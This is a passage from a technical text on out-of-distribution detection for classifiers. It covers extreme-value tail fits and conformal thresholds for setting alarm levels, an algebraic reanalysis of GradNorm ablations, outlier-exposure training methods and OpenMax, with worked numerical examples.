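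For a trained classifier, the procedure starts with n familiar inputs that played no part in training. Training inputs won't do, because the network has learned to be confident about them and their entropies would make the tail look too short. The operator chooses a threshold t, counts the N scores above it and computes their excesses y_1, …, y_N. Maximum likelihood then picks the σ and ξ under which these excesses are most probable, by maximising

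−N log σ − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ_i log(1 + ξy_i/σ)

No formula gives the estimates directly, so a computer has to search for them. The usual normal approximation to their error requires ξ above −1/2, and when ξ is below −1 the estimates are not guaranteed to converge. This could be a problem for a score whose values cluster near its maximum.

If excesses over t follow a GPD with shape ξ and scale σ, excesses over any higher threshold v also follow a GPD, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − t). For ξ below 1, the average excess over v is [σ + ξ(v − t)]/(1 − ξ), which is a straight line in v. We can therefore check the fit by plotting the average excess against v and re-estimating ξ as the threshold rises. A bend in the plot, or estimates of ξ that keep drifting, suggests that t is too low.

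The fitted tail gives the chance that a familiar score exceeds a level z:

P(X > z) ≈ (N/n) [1 + ξ(z − t)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

Setting this equal to the wanted false-alarm rate q and solving for z gives the alarm level:

z = t + (σ/ξ)[(qn/N)^(−ξ) − 1]

When ξ = 0, the formula becomes z = t + σ log(N/(qn)). The level z must exceed t, so q must be smaller than N/n.

### An alarm level for entropy

Suppose a ten-class digit classifier has processed n = 10,000 held-out digits, and N = 200 of them have an entropy above t = 1.2. The numbers are invented. A fit gives σ = 0.3 and ξ = −0.3, and the operator wants q = 0.001. Then qn/N is 0.05, 0.05 to the power 0.3 is 0.407, and σ/ξ is −1, so

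z = 1.2 − (0.407 − 1) ≈ 1.79

If the fit is good, the 200 high entropies should exceed 1.2 by 0.23 on average. About 61 of them should lie above 1.5 and exceed it by only 0.16 on average.

The fitted endpoint is 1.2 + 0.3/0.3 = 2.2, a little below the ceiling of log 10 = 2.30. This endpoint is only an estimate from 200 values, so it would be unwise to conclude from it that no digit could have an entropy of 2.25. The negative ξ is still useful because it keeps the alarm level in a range that entropy can reach. If the operator had assumed an exponential tail with the same σ, the alarm level would be 2.10 at q = 0.001 and 2.79 at q = 0.0001. The second level is above the ceiling, so a detector using it would never raise an alarm.

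An even split over six digits has an entropy of log 6, also about 1.79, so this detector flags an output only if it is roughly that evenly spread. Photographs in Hendrycks and Gimpel's test had an average top probability of 87%. An output with that top probability has an entropy of at most 0.67, which is too low for the detector to flag.

### How much the choice of t matters

The alarm level depends on the choice of t. A high t leaves few excesses, which makes the estimates noisy, while a low t includes ordinary scores to which the limit theorem doesn't apply, which biases the fit. Belzile and Davison call the choice critical and review more than 40 procedures for making it. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), however, hold in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* that the exact value matters little as long as it is high enough. They use the level that 98% of the scores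 stay below, as in the entropy example.

Part of the disagreement disappears when the fit is used to estimate a high quantile rather than ξ itself. Belzile and Davison fitted tails to 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua. Their maximum likelihood estimates of ξ varied a good deal with the threshold, but the estimated 100-year rainfall stayed roughly constant, because errors in σ and ξ tend to offset each other. In the entropy example, ξ has a standard error of (1 + ξ)/√N, about 0.05, which is a sixth of its value, but the standard error of the alarm level is only about 0.03.

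This doesn't make a fixed 98% rule safe. In theory, the share of scores above t should shrink as the sample grows, so that both bias and noise disappear. Belzile and Davison also suggest at least 20 excesses whatever the sample size, and warn that maximum likelihood estimates can be badly biased in small samples. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) notes that results can be highly sensitive to the choice of threshold when few values lie above the candidates. It carries this uncertainty through to the final level instead of treating t as known.

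### Updating the level as inputs arrive

Siffer and colleagues turned the calculation into an algorithm called SPOT, for streams of measurements. It fits a first tail to about 1,000 values and computes t and z. After that, it handles each new value in one of three ways:

- A value above z raises an alarm and stays out of the model.
- A value between t and z adds its excess to the stored ones, and the algorithm refits the GPD and recomputes z.
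- A value below t only increases the count n.

The threshold t stays fixed. In a test on streams of 15,000 normally distributed numbers with q = 0.001, the computed level came close to the true one, 3.09, and the error shrank as more values arrived. Starting with 300 values rather than 5,000 made little difference in the end. On a laptop, each step took about a third of a millisecond on average, and the algorithm stored roughly 2% of the stream.

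Siffer and colleagues also ran SPOT on recorded network traffic, where a burst of connection requests can mean someone is scanning for weak points. The score was the share of such requests in each 50-millisecond window. At q = 0.0001, the algorithm caught 86% of the attack traffic with less than 4% false positives. The 4% can't be compared directly with q, because q refers to windows, whereas the researchers counted individual traffic flows and flagged every flow in a window that triggered an alarm.

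SPOT assumes independent values from a distribution that doesn't change. A variant, DSPOT, subtracts a moving average of recent normal values, so it can follow a slow drift. But in a run on satellite measurements of a magnetic field, its upper alarm level stayed too high after the large upward peaks had stopped, because the algorithm kept all the earlier peaks in its model. Siffer and colleagues suggest storing only the most recent peaks.

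A stream of classifier entropies creates two further problems. The algorithm adds unfamiliar inputs that score between t and z to the model as if they were familiar, and a steady supply of them raises the alarm level. It also discards familiar inputs that score above z. In the entropy example, these make up one in 20 of the familiar scores above t, and leaving them out makes the tail look shorter than it is.

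### Why the ranking stays the same

A fitted tail can convert each entropy into an estimate of the probability that a familiar input scores at least that high. An entropy of 1.79 becomes 0.1%, and higher entropies become smaller probabilities. The conversion doesn't change which of two inputs ranks as stranger, so AUROC and FPR95 stay the same.

The argument requires a strict conversion, in which different scores always get different values. Above the fitted endpoint of 2.2, every entropy gets a probability of zero, so inputs at 2.21 and 2.29 become tied. This can change the AUROC slightly, but only by losing information. A single tail fit to one score can improve only the choice of alarm level, so if a paper reports a higher AUROC after such a fit, the gain must come from another part of the method.

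Fitting a separate tail for each predicted class makes the conversion from entropy to tail probability depend on the class. Suppose that 2% of familiar inputs in each class exceed the threshold, that the tail for "8" is the one above, and that the tail for "1" starts at 0.6 with σ = 0.15 and ξ = −0.3. An input labelled "1" with an entropy of 0.9 then has a tail probability of 0.09%, while one labelled "8" with an entropy of 1.3 has a tail probability of 1.4%. The first input is more unusual for its class despite its lower entropy, because the classifier is rarely that unsure about a "1".

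Bendale and Boult fitted a separate Weibull tail to each class. Atienza and colleagues do the same with GPDs, because a single fit could reject good members of a varied class and accept unfamiliar inputs in a less varied one. Separate fits leave less data for each tail. If 10,000 digits divide evenly among ten classes, the top 2% of each class contains 20 scores, the minimum that Belzile and Davison suggest. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the top 2% of a class is a single image.

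Both theorems describe only the scores of familiar inputs, so the fit controls false alarms but gives no detection rate. In the entropy example, a detector with an alarm level of 1.79 might catch nearly all photographs or almost none, depending on how often the classifier spreads its probability over six or more digits. A tail probability of 0.1% means that about 0.1% of familiar inputs score at least that high, not that the input has a 0.1% chance of being familiar. That chance also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are and how they score.

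### Counting instead of extrapolating

The simplest alternative to a fitted tail is an empirical quantile. With 10,000 familiar scores and q = 0.001, the operator takes the tenth-highest as the alarm level. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn held-out scores into error guarantees, adds a small correction. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the following quantity for a new input with score s:

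p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

The detector raises an alarm if p ≤ q. For a familiar input, the chance of this is at most q for any sample size and any distribution of scores, provided that the new input and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The bound holds because a new familiar score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places among the held-out scores.

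The guarantee is an average over all the held-out sets the operator might have collected. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) showed how the false-alarm rate varies between sets by splitting about 530,000 photographs of house numbers into 53 sets of 10,000. They set a threshold on each set for a false-alarm rate of 10% and measured the actual rate on the remaining images. The rates varied around 10% and closely matched the Beta distribution that theory predicts, which has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

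The actual false-alarm rate varies with the held-out set used to choose the cutoff. This variation hardly matters at a target rate q of 10%, but at q = 0.001 the actual rate should, in theory, fall between 0.05% and 0.17% for 95% of held-out sets of 10,000 scores. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) objects that an average guarantee doesn't protect someone who has only one held-out set. A stricter guarantee keeps the rate at or below q with probability 1 − δ over the choice of that set. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) finds the necessary cutoff by a numerical search in the Beta distribution. For q = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, the cutoff moves from the tenth-highest of the 10,000 scores to the sixth-highest. This lowers the average false-alarm rate to 0.06% but makes the detector miss more unfamiliar inputs, a trade-off that *Conformal Anomaly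 Detection in Python* (2026) also describes.

When q is below 1/(n + 1), counting cannot raise an alarm for any score, because the smallest possible p is larger than q. For q = 0.001, the average guarantee needs at least 999 held-out inputs, and the stricter guarantee with δ = 0.1 needs at least 2,302.

A fitted tail has no such limit, but its errors grow further into the tail. The table compares the two approaches for the entropy example. Each error listed is one standard error of the actual false-alarm rate, relative to the target, calculated assuming that scores are independent and the tail follows a GPD exactly.

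| Wanted false-alarm rate | Familiar scores expected above the level | Error when counting | Error with the GPD | GPD alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 4% | not applicable | below t |
| 0.1% | 10 | 32% | 23% | 1.79 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 100% | about 70% | 2.00 |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | no usable level | a twentieth to five times the target | 2.10 |

A tail model doesn't help at the 95% acceptance rate common in benchmarks, which rejects 5% of familiar inputs. At a 0.1% rejection rate it helps moderately, but a slight error in the model could easily cancel the benefit. It is most useful when the expected number of exceedances is about one or fewer, because counting is then very noisy or impossible, but the result depends heavily on the GPD assumption. If familiar inputs are easy to collect, gathering ten times as many is a safer way to reach a 0.01% rejection rate than relying on the tail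 model.

Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) tested a combination of the two approaches in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*. Their scores were regression errors rather than classifier outputs, but the threshold problem is the same. In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 held-out scores and target rates from 0.1% down to 0.001%, the plain GPD level was often too low for the strictest targets and smallest samples. Using the upper end of a confidence interval for the level worked better. To reach a rate of 0.1%, one can take the 99.95% confidence limit for the level that 99.95% of scores stay below. In the entropy example, this would raise the alarm level from 1.79 to nearly 2.0, about the entropy of an even split over seven digits.

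The most cautious version of their method met the target on average in nearly every setting. In the hardest setting, with only 50 excesses, its computation failed in up to 85% of the repetitions. The method's guarantee also holds only if the confidence interval is right, which again depends on the GPD.

Engelke and colleagues emphasise that all extrapolation needs assumptions, which are very hard to test because the region of interest contains almost no data. For example, in their study of the river Aare, Pasche and colleagues expected 1.4 exceedances at their strictest level in 38 years of daily measurements, too few to tell a good model from a mediocre one.

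### Ties and dependent scores

Scores often repeat, for example when a service rounds its probabilities to two decimals. Bates and colleagues note that the conformal method's guarantee still holds when scores are not continuous, though the detector may then raise fewer alarms than q allows. The GPD is a continuous distribution, so heavy rounding above t makes the fit less trustworthy. Belzile and Davison mention one estimator of ξ that fails completely when values are tied. Ties among very confident outputs do no harm, since their entropies are near zero, far from the alarm level.

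Dependence between scores is a more serious problem. At 30 frames per second, 10,000 frames from a car's camera cover less than six minutes, and one confusing junction can produce a long run of high entropies. According to Bücher and Zhou, the peaks-over-threshold estimate still converges to the right quantile in such data, but with more variance. Block maxima need an additional correction based on the extremal index, which measures how strongly high values cluster. If high entropies come in runs of ten frames, 200 excesses may carry little more information than 20 independent ones.

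The standard error formulas assume independence, so they would make the alarm level look much more certain than it is. The conformal guarantee has a similar weakness, because neighbouring frames are not exchangeable with frames from another day. Even when the alarm level is correct, q is a share of frames, not a number of incidents. If alarms come in runs of ten, q = 0.001 means about one run in every 10,000 frames rather than ten scattered alarms.

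## Ablation experiments on divergence scores

Fitting a tail doesn't change how a score ranks inputs, so separating unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones more accurately requires a different score. Huang and colleagues proposed GradNorm in 2021 and supported it with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a method at a time and measure the effect. Igoe and colleagues ran further comparisons in 2022 and came to a different view of why the method works. In this section, a high score again means that an input looks familiar.

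### From a gradient to a product

GradNorm measures how sharply KL(u‖p) would change if the weights of the last layer changed. In the logit form of the divergence, the derivative of log Σ_j exp(z_j) with respect to the logit z_k is p_k, and that of the average z̄ is 1/C, so

∂KL(u‖p)/∂z_k = p_k − 1/C

The weight W_kj connects feature h_j to class k. It affects only the logit z_k, which changes by h_j for each unit of change in the weight. By the chain rule,

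∂KL(u‖p)/∂W_kj = (p_k − 1/C) h_j

GradNorm adds up the absolute values of all these derivatives, which is the L1 norm of the gradient. Each one is a class factor times a feature factor, so the double sum splits into a product:

S(x) = Σ_k Σ_j |p_k − 1/C| |h_j| = ‖h‖₁ Σ_k |p_k − 1/C| = 2 ‖h‖₁ TV(p, u)

Here ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute feature values, and TV(p, u) is the total variation distance between p and the uniform distribution u. Dividing the logits by a temperature T multiplies every derivative by 1/T, which makes the score (2/T) ‖h‖₁ TV(p, u). An ordinary run of the classifier produces h and p, so a detector can compute GradNorm without backpropagating to calculate gradients.

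Output A from the earlier four-class example, with 97% on one class, has a total variation of 0.72. If its features are 2, 0 and 1, which add up to 3, its score is 2 × 3 × 0.72 = 4.32. Output B, which is split between two classes, has a total variation of 0.50. It would score higher than A if its features added up to more than 4.32, because large features can make up for a low total variation.

With 1,000 classes, total variation from uniform barely falls when the classifier splits its probability among a few of them. This could be an advantage on ImageNet, because an even split over ten similar dog breeds lowers the MSP to 0.10 but total variation only to 0.99.

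### GradNorm on ImageNet

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a ResNetv2-101, a 101-layer ImageNet classifier. The unfamiliar images were plants and animals from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and surfaces from Textures, with overlapping classes removed. The table gives averages over these four collections.

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 54.70% | 86.31% |
| Energy | 71.03% | 82.74% |
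| ODIN | 72.99% | 82.56% |
| MSP | 76.96% | 79.29% |
| Mahalanobis | 81.69% | 62.02% |
| Feature term of GradNorm alone | 71.00% | 74.65% |
| Output term of GradNorm alone | 73.18% | 81.66% |

GradNorm did much better than the detectors then in common use, although it still accepted more than half of the unfamiliar images. The last two rows show that each factor alone does about as well as the energy score on FPR95, while their product does 16 points better. The two factors must therefore miss partly different images.

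GradNorm's advantage was less consistent on other networks. On a DenseNet-121, another ImageNet classifier, its FPR95 was 41.00%, compared with 51.29% for the energy score, but its AUROC was less than one point higher. On a small network trained on CIFAR-10, GradNorm had the best average FPR95, at 28.39%, but when the unfamiliar images were scenes from Places365, it accepted 57.85% of them, while the energy score accepted 46.48%.

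The temperature experiments independently check the formula. As T approaches zero, nearly every output puts all its probability on one class. Total variation is then almost constant, so only the size of the features can affect the ranking. At T = 1/16, GradNorm's FPR95 was 70.95%, almost exactly that of the feature term alone.

Huang and colleagues also found that GradNorm did much better than KL(u‖p) used directly as a score, and they took this as evidence for the value of gradients. But the comparison changes two things. Taking the gradient replaces KL(u‖p), which near-zero probabilities can inflate, with a bounded divergence, and it also brings in the features. Bringing in the features probably matters more, because the output term alone did slightly worse on average than the energy score, which differs from KL(u‖p) only by the average logit and a constant.

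### Which gradient, and which norm

Using gradients from beyond the last layer made the results worse. Average FPR95 was 54.70% with the gradients of the last layer, 69.35% with those of all the weights, and 73.52% with those of the first block of layers. If gradients carried special information about unfamiliar inputs, one might expect the rest of the network to add to what the last layer provides.

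The choice of norm had an even larger effect. FPR95 rose to 76.83% with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives, and to 83.56% with the L∞ norm, which uses only the largest derivative. Huang and colleagues suggest that these norms give too much weight to the largest elements. The gradient is a product of two vectors, so each of these norms is the product of the two vectors' norms. Changing the norm therefore changes both the feature term and the output term, and the experiment can't show which was responsible for the increase.

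No single norm was best on every dataset. On Textures, an exponent of 0.8 gave an FPR95 of 33.40%, against 61.42% for L1. Huang and colleagues compared layers and norms on the same four datasets they used for the main result, so GradNorm's reported lead may be somewhat overstated, even though the finished method has nothing to tune.

Another ablation replaced the uniform target with a one-hot target, which puts all the probability on the class the network predicted. FPR95 on SUN rose by 48 points to about 95%, which is what a detector that guesses at random would get. Huang and colleagues conclude that a good score must use all the labels. The algebra suggests a simpler reason. With a one-hot target, the L1 norm of the gradient is

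2 ‖h‖₁ (1 − MSP)

A familiar image tends to have larger features, which raise this quantity, and a more confident output, which lowers it, but in GradNorm both raise the score.

GradNorm also got worse as networks grew. Its FPR95 rose from about 56% for a 101-layer network of standard width to 66% for one three times as wide, while its AUROC fell from 85% to 79%. Huang and colleagues suspect that excess parameters make the gradients of familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart. They give no MSP or energy results for the wider networks, so the decline may not be specific to GradNorm.

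### The same information without gradients

Igoe and colleagues separated the two factors and combined them with other scores. Their small-scale tests used classifiers trained on MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers or CIFAR-10 photographs, and used each of the other two datasets as unfamiliar inputs, giving six pairs. For ImageNet, they used the same network and image collections as Huang and colleagues. The figures are average AUROCs.

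| Score | Six small pairs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.932 | 0.792 |
| Total variation | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| Energy | 0.910 | 0.827 |
| ‖h‖₁ × MSP | 0.913 | 0.821 |
| ‖h‖₁ × total variation (GradNorm) | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| ‖h‖₁ × energy | 0.896 | 0.879 |

On the small data sets, total variation did better on average without the feature term. The feature term raised the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.995 for a CIFAR-10 classifier given house numbers, but lowered it in the other five of the six pairs. The largest loss, from 0.974 to 0.896, was for the MNIST classifier given CIFAR-10 photographs. A busy photograph may activate more of a digit classifier's features than a few pen strokes on a blank background, so large features would indicate an unfamiliar input. The difference of 0.003 between total variation and the MSP is too small to mean much, given how widely the results vary between pairs.

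On ImageNet, multiplying by the feature term improved all three output scores in the table. The best product, feature size times energy, beat GradNorm on all four image collections. This product is not the gradient of KL(u‖p), so GradNorm's performance does not depend on its derivation from that gradient.

Igoe and colleagues also invented a gradient score of their own, ExGrad. It calculates the norm of the gradient for each possible label and averages the results, weighting each label by the probability the network gives it. For the last layer this simplifies to

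2 ‖h‖₁ Σ_k p_k (1 − p_k)

ExGrad did better than GradNorm on the small data sets, with an AUROC of 0.925, but fell to 0.694 on ImageNet. The sum over classes alone did much better there, at 0.799. Igoe and colleagues say it is unclear why the features didn't help. The likely reason is the same conflict as with the one-hot target, because the sum is low for a confident output while the features of a familiar image are large.

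That can't explain a second exception, VarSum, which is the sum of squared probabilities. VarSum rises with confidence, yet multiplying it by ‖h‖₁ also lowered its ImageNet AUROC, from 0.799 to 0.748. On all four image collections, the product's AUROC is within half a point of what Huang and colleagues report for the features alone, so VarSum must have had almost no influence on the product. This could happen if the calculation averaged over the 1,000 classes instead of summing, because VarSum would then barely vary between images.

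Another experiment tested Jinsol Lee and Ghassan AlRegib's 2020 explanation for why gradients reveal unfamiliar inputs. They argued that a network has not learned the features a new kind of input requires, so fitting that input would take large changes to the weights. GradNorm relies on the opposite pattern, in which familiar inputs produce larger gradients. Igoe and colleagues pointed out that a network can fit a single input without learning new features, so they built a score from the gradient of a harder task, fitting the new input together with one training example from each class. If gradients revealed unfamiliar inputs because those inputs require new features, the gradient of the whole network should have been more informative than that of the last layer. But the whole network's average AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.925 for the last layer.

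These results refute the idea that GradNorm works because it uses information found only in gradients. For the last layer, the algebra alone refutes it, since the score is a function of h and p. The evidence is weaker for deeper layers, because summing thousands of derivatives may be a poor way to extract whatever information they contain. Igoe and colleagues leave open that gradients could be useful in some other form.

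There is still a case for combining features with outputs on large classifiers. Igoe and colleagues paired 12 measures of the size of h with each of four output scores. The best pair, the energy score and a norm of exponent 0.3, reached an AUROC of 0.917 on ImageNet. This norm gives many moderately active features more weight than a few very active ones. They note that the comparison isn't quite fair, because they used the test images to pick the best of the 48 combinations.

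### Training towards uniform outputs

All of these detectors leave the classifier as it is, and so they depend on unfamiliar inputs happening to get flatter outputs. Another line of research trains the classifier to produce them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, added a term to the training loss:

average of −log p_y over familiar inputs + β × average of KL(u‖p) over outliers

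The first term is the usual cross-entropy, with y the correct class. The second, weighted by β, penalises any departure from a uniform output on a set of training outliers. The gradient of this second term with respect to the logits is again p_k − 1/C. GradNorm only measures this quantity, whereas here training uses it to update the network's weights.

The results depended heavily on the choice of outliers. Lee and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it detected practically all the unfamiliar ones. Its detection rate for scenes from LSUN, a collection not used in training, rose from 46.3% to 100%. In the reverse experiment, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with house numbers as outliers detected 99.8% of house numbers, up from 13.7%, but its detection rate for LSUN scenes fell from 14.0% to 10.5%.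 The network had apparently learned to recognise house numbers rather than unfamiliar images in general.

Lee and colleagues argued that the best outliers lie just outside the familiar data. In a two-dimensional example, 100 outliers spread over a large square left the classifier overconfident near the familiar points. When the same number were placed in a smaller square around the data, the classifier was confident only in the familiar region. To produce such outliers for images, they trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. An extra term rewarded the generator for images on which the classifier's output was close to uniform. With generated outliers, the CIFAR-10 classifier's catch rate for LSUN rose to 39.1%. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) later found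 that, even after much tuning, the generated points covered only part of the boundary around the familiar data.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, replaced the generator with a large collection of real images. Their method, Outlier Exposure, briefly retrains a finished classifier with essentially the same loss. For CIFAR classifiers, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web, after removal of the images that also appear in CIFAR. The test outliers came from other data sets. The score was the MSP before and after, so any improvement came from the training:

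| Familiar data | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Places365 | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 82.7% | 97.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the GAN raised the AUROC of the MSP from 88.1% to 89.6%, and retraining the same network on real outliers raised it to 97.2%. This comparison may understate the GAN's performance, because Hendrycks and colleagues used the GAN code with its default settings, whereas Lee and colleagues had tuned the settings for each kind of test image.

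The variety of the training outliers seems to matter more than their closeness to the familiar images. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outliers came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and familiar images with added noise didn't help with new kinds of outliers either. But a house-number classifier became better at detecting emojis after exposure to varied natural photographs. These results fit the failure Lee and colleagues saw when all the outliers were house numbers. The number of outliers mattered less, since 50,000 of the web images worked almost as well as the larger samples.

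### A loss that needs no outliers

Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, changed the training loss without using outliers. In their IsoMax loss, each class has a learned prototype in the space of the penultimate features, and its logit is minus the distance from h to that prototype. The method multiplies all logits by 10 during training and drops this factor when the classifier is in use, which is the same as setting the temperature to 10.

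Suppose a ten-class network places an image at distance 1 from one prototype and distance 2 from the other nine. With the factor, the nearest class gets a probability of 99.96%, so the training loss is already close to zero and further training does little to move the image closer. Without the factor, the probability is 23% and the entropy is 2.23, close to the maximum of 2.30. Familiar images therefore also get nearly uniform outputs. Detection is still possible because it depends only on the ranking of the entropies.

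The experiments separate the effect of the loss from that of the score. Macêdo and colleagues trained two kinds of network on each of three data sets and tested each network on three kinds of unfamiliar image. Averaged over these 18 cases, the results are:

| Training loss | Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | MSP | 86.6% | 52% |
| Ordinary | Entropy | 87.4% | 50% |
| IsoMax | MSP | 94.3% | 32% |
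| IsoMax | Entropy | 95.5% | 27% |

On ordinary networks, replacing the MSP with entropy, or equivalently KL(p‖u), added less than one point of AUROC. Entropy was slightly worse than the MSP in two of the 18 cases. Changing the loss while keeping the same score added almost eight points. Using all the class probabilities therefore gains little when the network is overconfident, as Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2020) state in an expanded paper of the same title. All classes but the predicted one then have probabilities near zero, and entropy gives these almost no weight.

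Adjusting the temperature of a trained network doesn't give the full benefit of training with a higher factor. When Macêdo and colleagues trained with a factor of 1 and then tried temperatures of 0.1 and 10, detection was worse than after training with a factor of 10. The factor affects what every layer learns, and rescaling the output can't reproduce that. On an ordinary network, a divergence score therefore mostly lacks a suitable output to measure. The information missing from the output may exist in the features, as the ImageNet results for GradNorm suggest, or the network may never have learned it.

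IsoMax does not solve the problem in every case. When networks trained on CIFAR-100 were tested on house numbers, 76% to 80% of the unfamiliar images still passed the entropy test.

### Softer targets for outliers

Outlier Exposure trains a classifier to give a uniform output for every outlier, even one that resembles a known class. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, argue that this discards useful information. In their example, a classifier trained on cats, dogs and trucks is shown a school bus as an outlier. The uniform target requires the classifier to treat the bus as no more like a truck than like a cat, an effect they call over-softening.

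The remedy is to use the network's own output, flattened by a temperature, as the target. If the network gives the bus 90% for "truck" and 5% for each of the two animals, a temperature of 4 turns this into a target of about 51%, 25% and 25%. Training pulls the output towards that target and adjusts the temperature to move the target closer to uniform. The temperature stays between 1 and 10, so the target can still favour "truck" over the animals.

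Wan and colleagues support the method with a theorem that gives an upper limit on the gap between the average scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Apart from a remainder that the theorem leaves unspecified, the limit is highest when every unfamiliar input gets an exactly uniform output, which is what Outlier Exposure aims for. The theorem doesn't settle whether softer targets are better. If they are, the reason must lie in how training on one set of outliers affects the network's response to other inputs, and only experiments can show that.

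Their experiments used a ResNet-18 and the test sets of OpenOOD v1.5. The table gives FPR95 on near and far OOD inputs:

| Method | CIFAR-10 near / far | CIFAR-100 near / far | ImageNet-200 near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ordinary training | 48.17% / 31.72% | 54.80% / 58.70% | 54.82% / 35.43% |
| Outlier Exposure | 19.84% / 13.13% | 30.73% / 54.82% | 52.55% / 35.18% |
| AOE | 17.44% / 10.62% | 30.09% / 46.12% | 50.83% / 33.08% |

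AOE beat Outlier Exposure in all six columns, but by more than three points only on far inputs for CIFAR-100. A fixed temperature of 4.5 did nearly as well on CIFAR-10, with 18.70% and 11.35%, so learning the temperature seems to matter less than using a target that isn't completely flat.

The CIFAR classifiers may have improved so much on near inputs because the training outliers and some of the near test images both came from Tiny ImageNet, although from different classes. Exposure to outliers helped much less on ImageNet-200, which contains 200 ImageNet classes and used the other 800 as outliers. On far inputs, it reduced the AUROC from 90.13% for the MSP after ordinary training to 88.21% with Outlier Exposure and 89.24% with AOE. LogitNorm, which normalises the length of the logit vector during training and uses no outliers, reached 93.31%.

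## Experiments with tail models on trained classifiers

Exposure to outliers requires retraining, which isn't an option for someone who has received a finished classifier, but a tail model needs only familiar data. The best-known experiments apply tail models to distances between logits or features rather than to output scores like entropy, so a large distance indicates an unfamiliar input.

### OpenMax

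OpenMax, Bendale and Boult's method, replaces the softmax with a calculation that includes an extra class for unknown inputs. It measures distances between logit vectors, because the logits also show which other classes an image resembles. A photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the logits for other sharks and for whales, but barely raises those for birds. An image that gets a high hammerhead logit without this pattern is suspicious.

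For each class, a Weibull distribution models the 20 largest distances of training images from their average logit vector. The fitted distribution function

F(d) = 1 − exp(−[(d − s)/λ]^κ)

estimates the probability that an input at distance d is an outlier for the class. It is zero for distances below s. For a new input, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and scales down the top ten. The class in position i keeps the share

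ω_i = 1 − [(10 − i)/10] F_i(d_i)

of its logit. The parts that the method removes add up to the logit of the unknown class, and a softmax over all C + 1 logits gives the final probabilities. OpenMax rejects the input if the unknown class wins or if the winning probability is below a threshold. (The formula printed in the paper has 1 − F_i in place of F_i, which would take the most from inputs close to the average. The accompanying explanation makes clear that F_i is meant.)

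The table compares a clearly written 8 with the cat photograph, whose logits were 5 for "8", 2 for "3" and 0 for the other digits. We assume that the average "8" has logits of 12 for "8", 5 for "3" and 0 elsewhere, that the average "3" has logits of 5 for "8", 12 for "3" and 0 elsewhere, and that both tails have s = 4, λ = 2 and κ = 2.

| | Cat photograph | Clear 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for "8" and "3" | 5, 2 | 11, 4 |
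| Softmax answer | "8", 91% | "8", 99.9% |
| Distance from the average "8" | 7.6 | 1.4 |
| Outlier probability for "8" | 0.96 | 0 |
| Revised logits for "8" and "3" | 0.7, 0.4 | 11, 0.8 |
| Logit of the unknown class | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| OpenMax answer | unknown, 97% | "8", 99.9% |

The photograph is far from both averages, so most of the value of its two positive logits goes to the unknown class. The clear 8 loses only part of its logit for "3".

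OpenMax computes everything from the logits, so it can't separate a photograph from a digit if both produce the same logits. It also depends on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax ignores. Adding 10 to every bias in the last layer would change neither the probabilities nor the distances, but it would give OpenMax larger logits to scale down. In the example of the clear 8, the unknown class would then get a logit of 39 and the class "8" a logit of 21, so OpenMax would reject the digit. Weight decay tends to keep the average logit near zero, so ordinary networks probably avoid such an extreme case.

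Bendale and Boult added OpenMax to AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, and tested it on 80,000 images. These included 50,000 ordinary validation images and 15,000 images from 360 classes in an earlier edition of ImageNet that were not in the training set. The other 15,000 were "fooling" images, artificial patterns that people can't recognise but that networks label with near certainty. With the best threshold for each method, OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than a threshold on the MSP did, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It handled 9,847 more correctly than AlexNet did with no rejection.

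OpenMax did especially well on the fooling images, which fits its rationale. An algorithm that raises one class's logit need not raise those of related classes in the right proportions. A real photograph of an unknown kind of shark is harder to reject because its logits may lie close to the average logits for a known kind, so Bendale and Boult also kept a threshold on the final probability.

The experiment doesn't show how much the Weibull fit contributed. Bendale and Boult considered applying a threshold to the distance, but they expected a single threshold to work badly because some classes spread out much more than others. A separate empirical threshold for each class would also have handled these differences, but they don't report testing this. The tail length worked mostly as a sensitivity setting. Longer tails made OpenMax reject more unfamiliar images, but beyond 20 distances it also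 rejected too many familiar ones. Bendale and Boult chose 20 based on these results, without checking where the limit theorem begins to apply.

OpenMax can also change the predicted class of an image it accepts, because scaling down the top logits can reorder the classes. Bendale and Boult show a validation image that AlexNet classifies correctly with the softmax and wrongly with OpenMax.

### New classifiers and detectors built from tails

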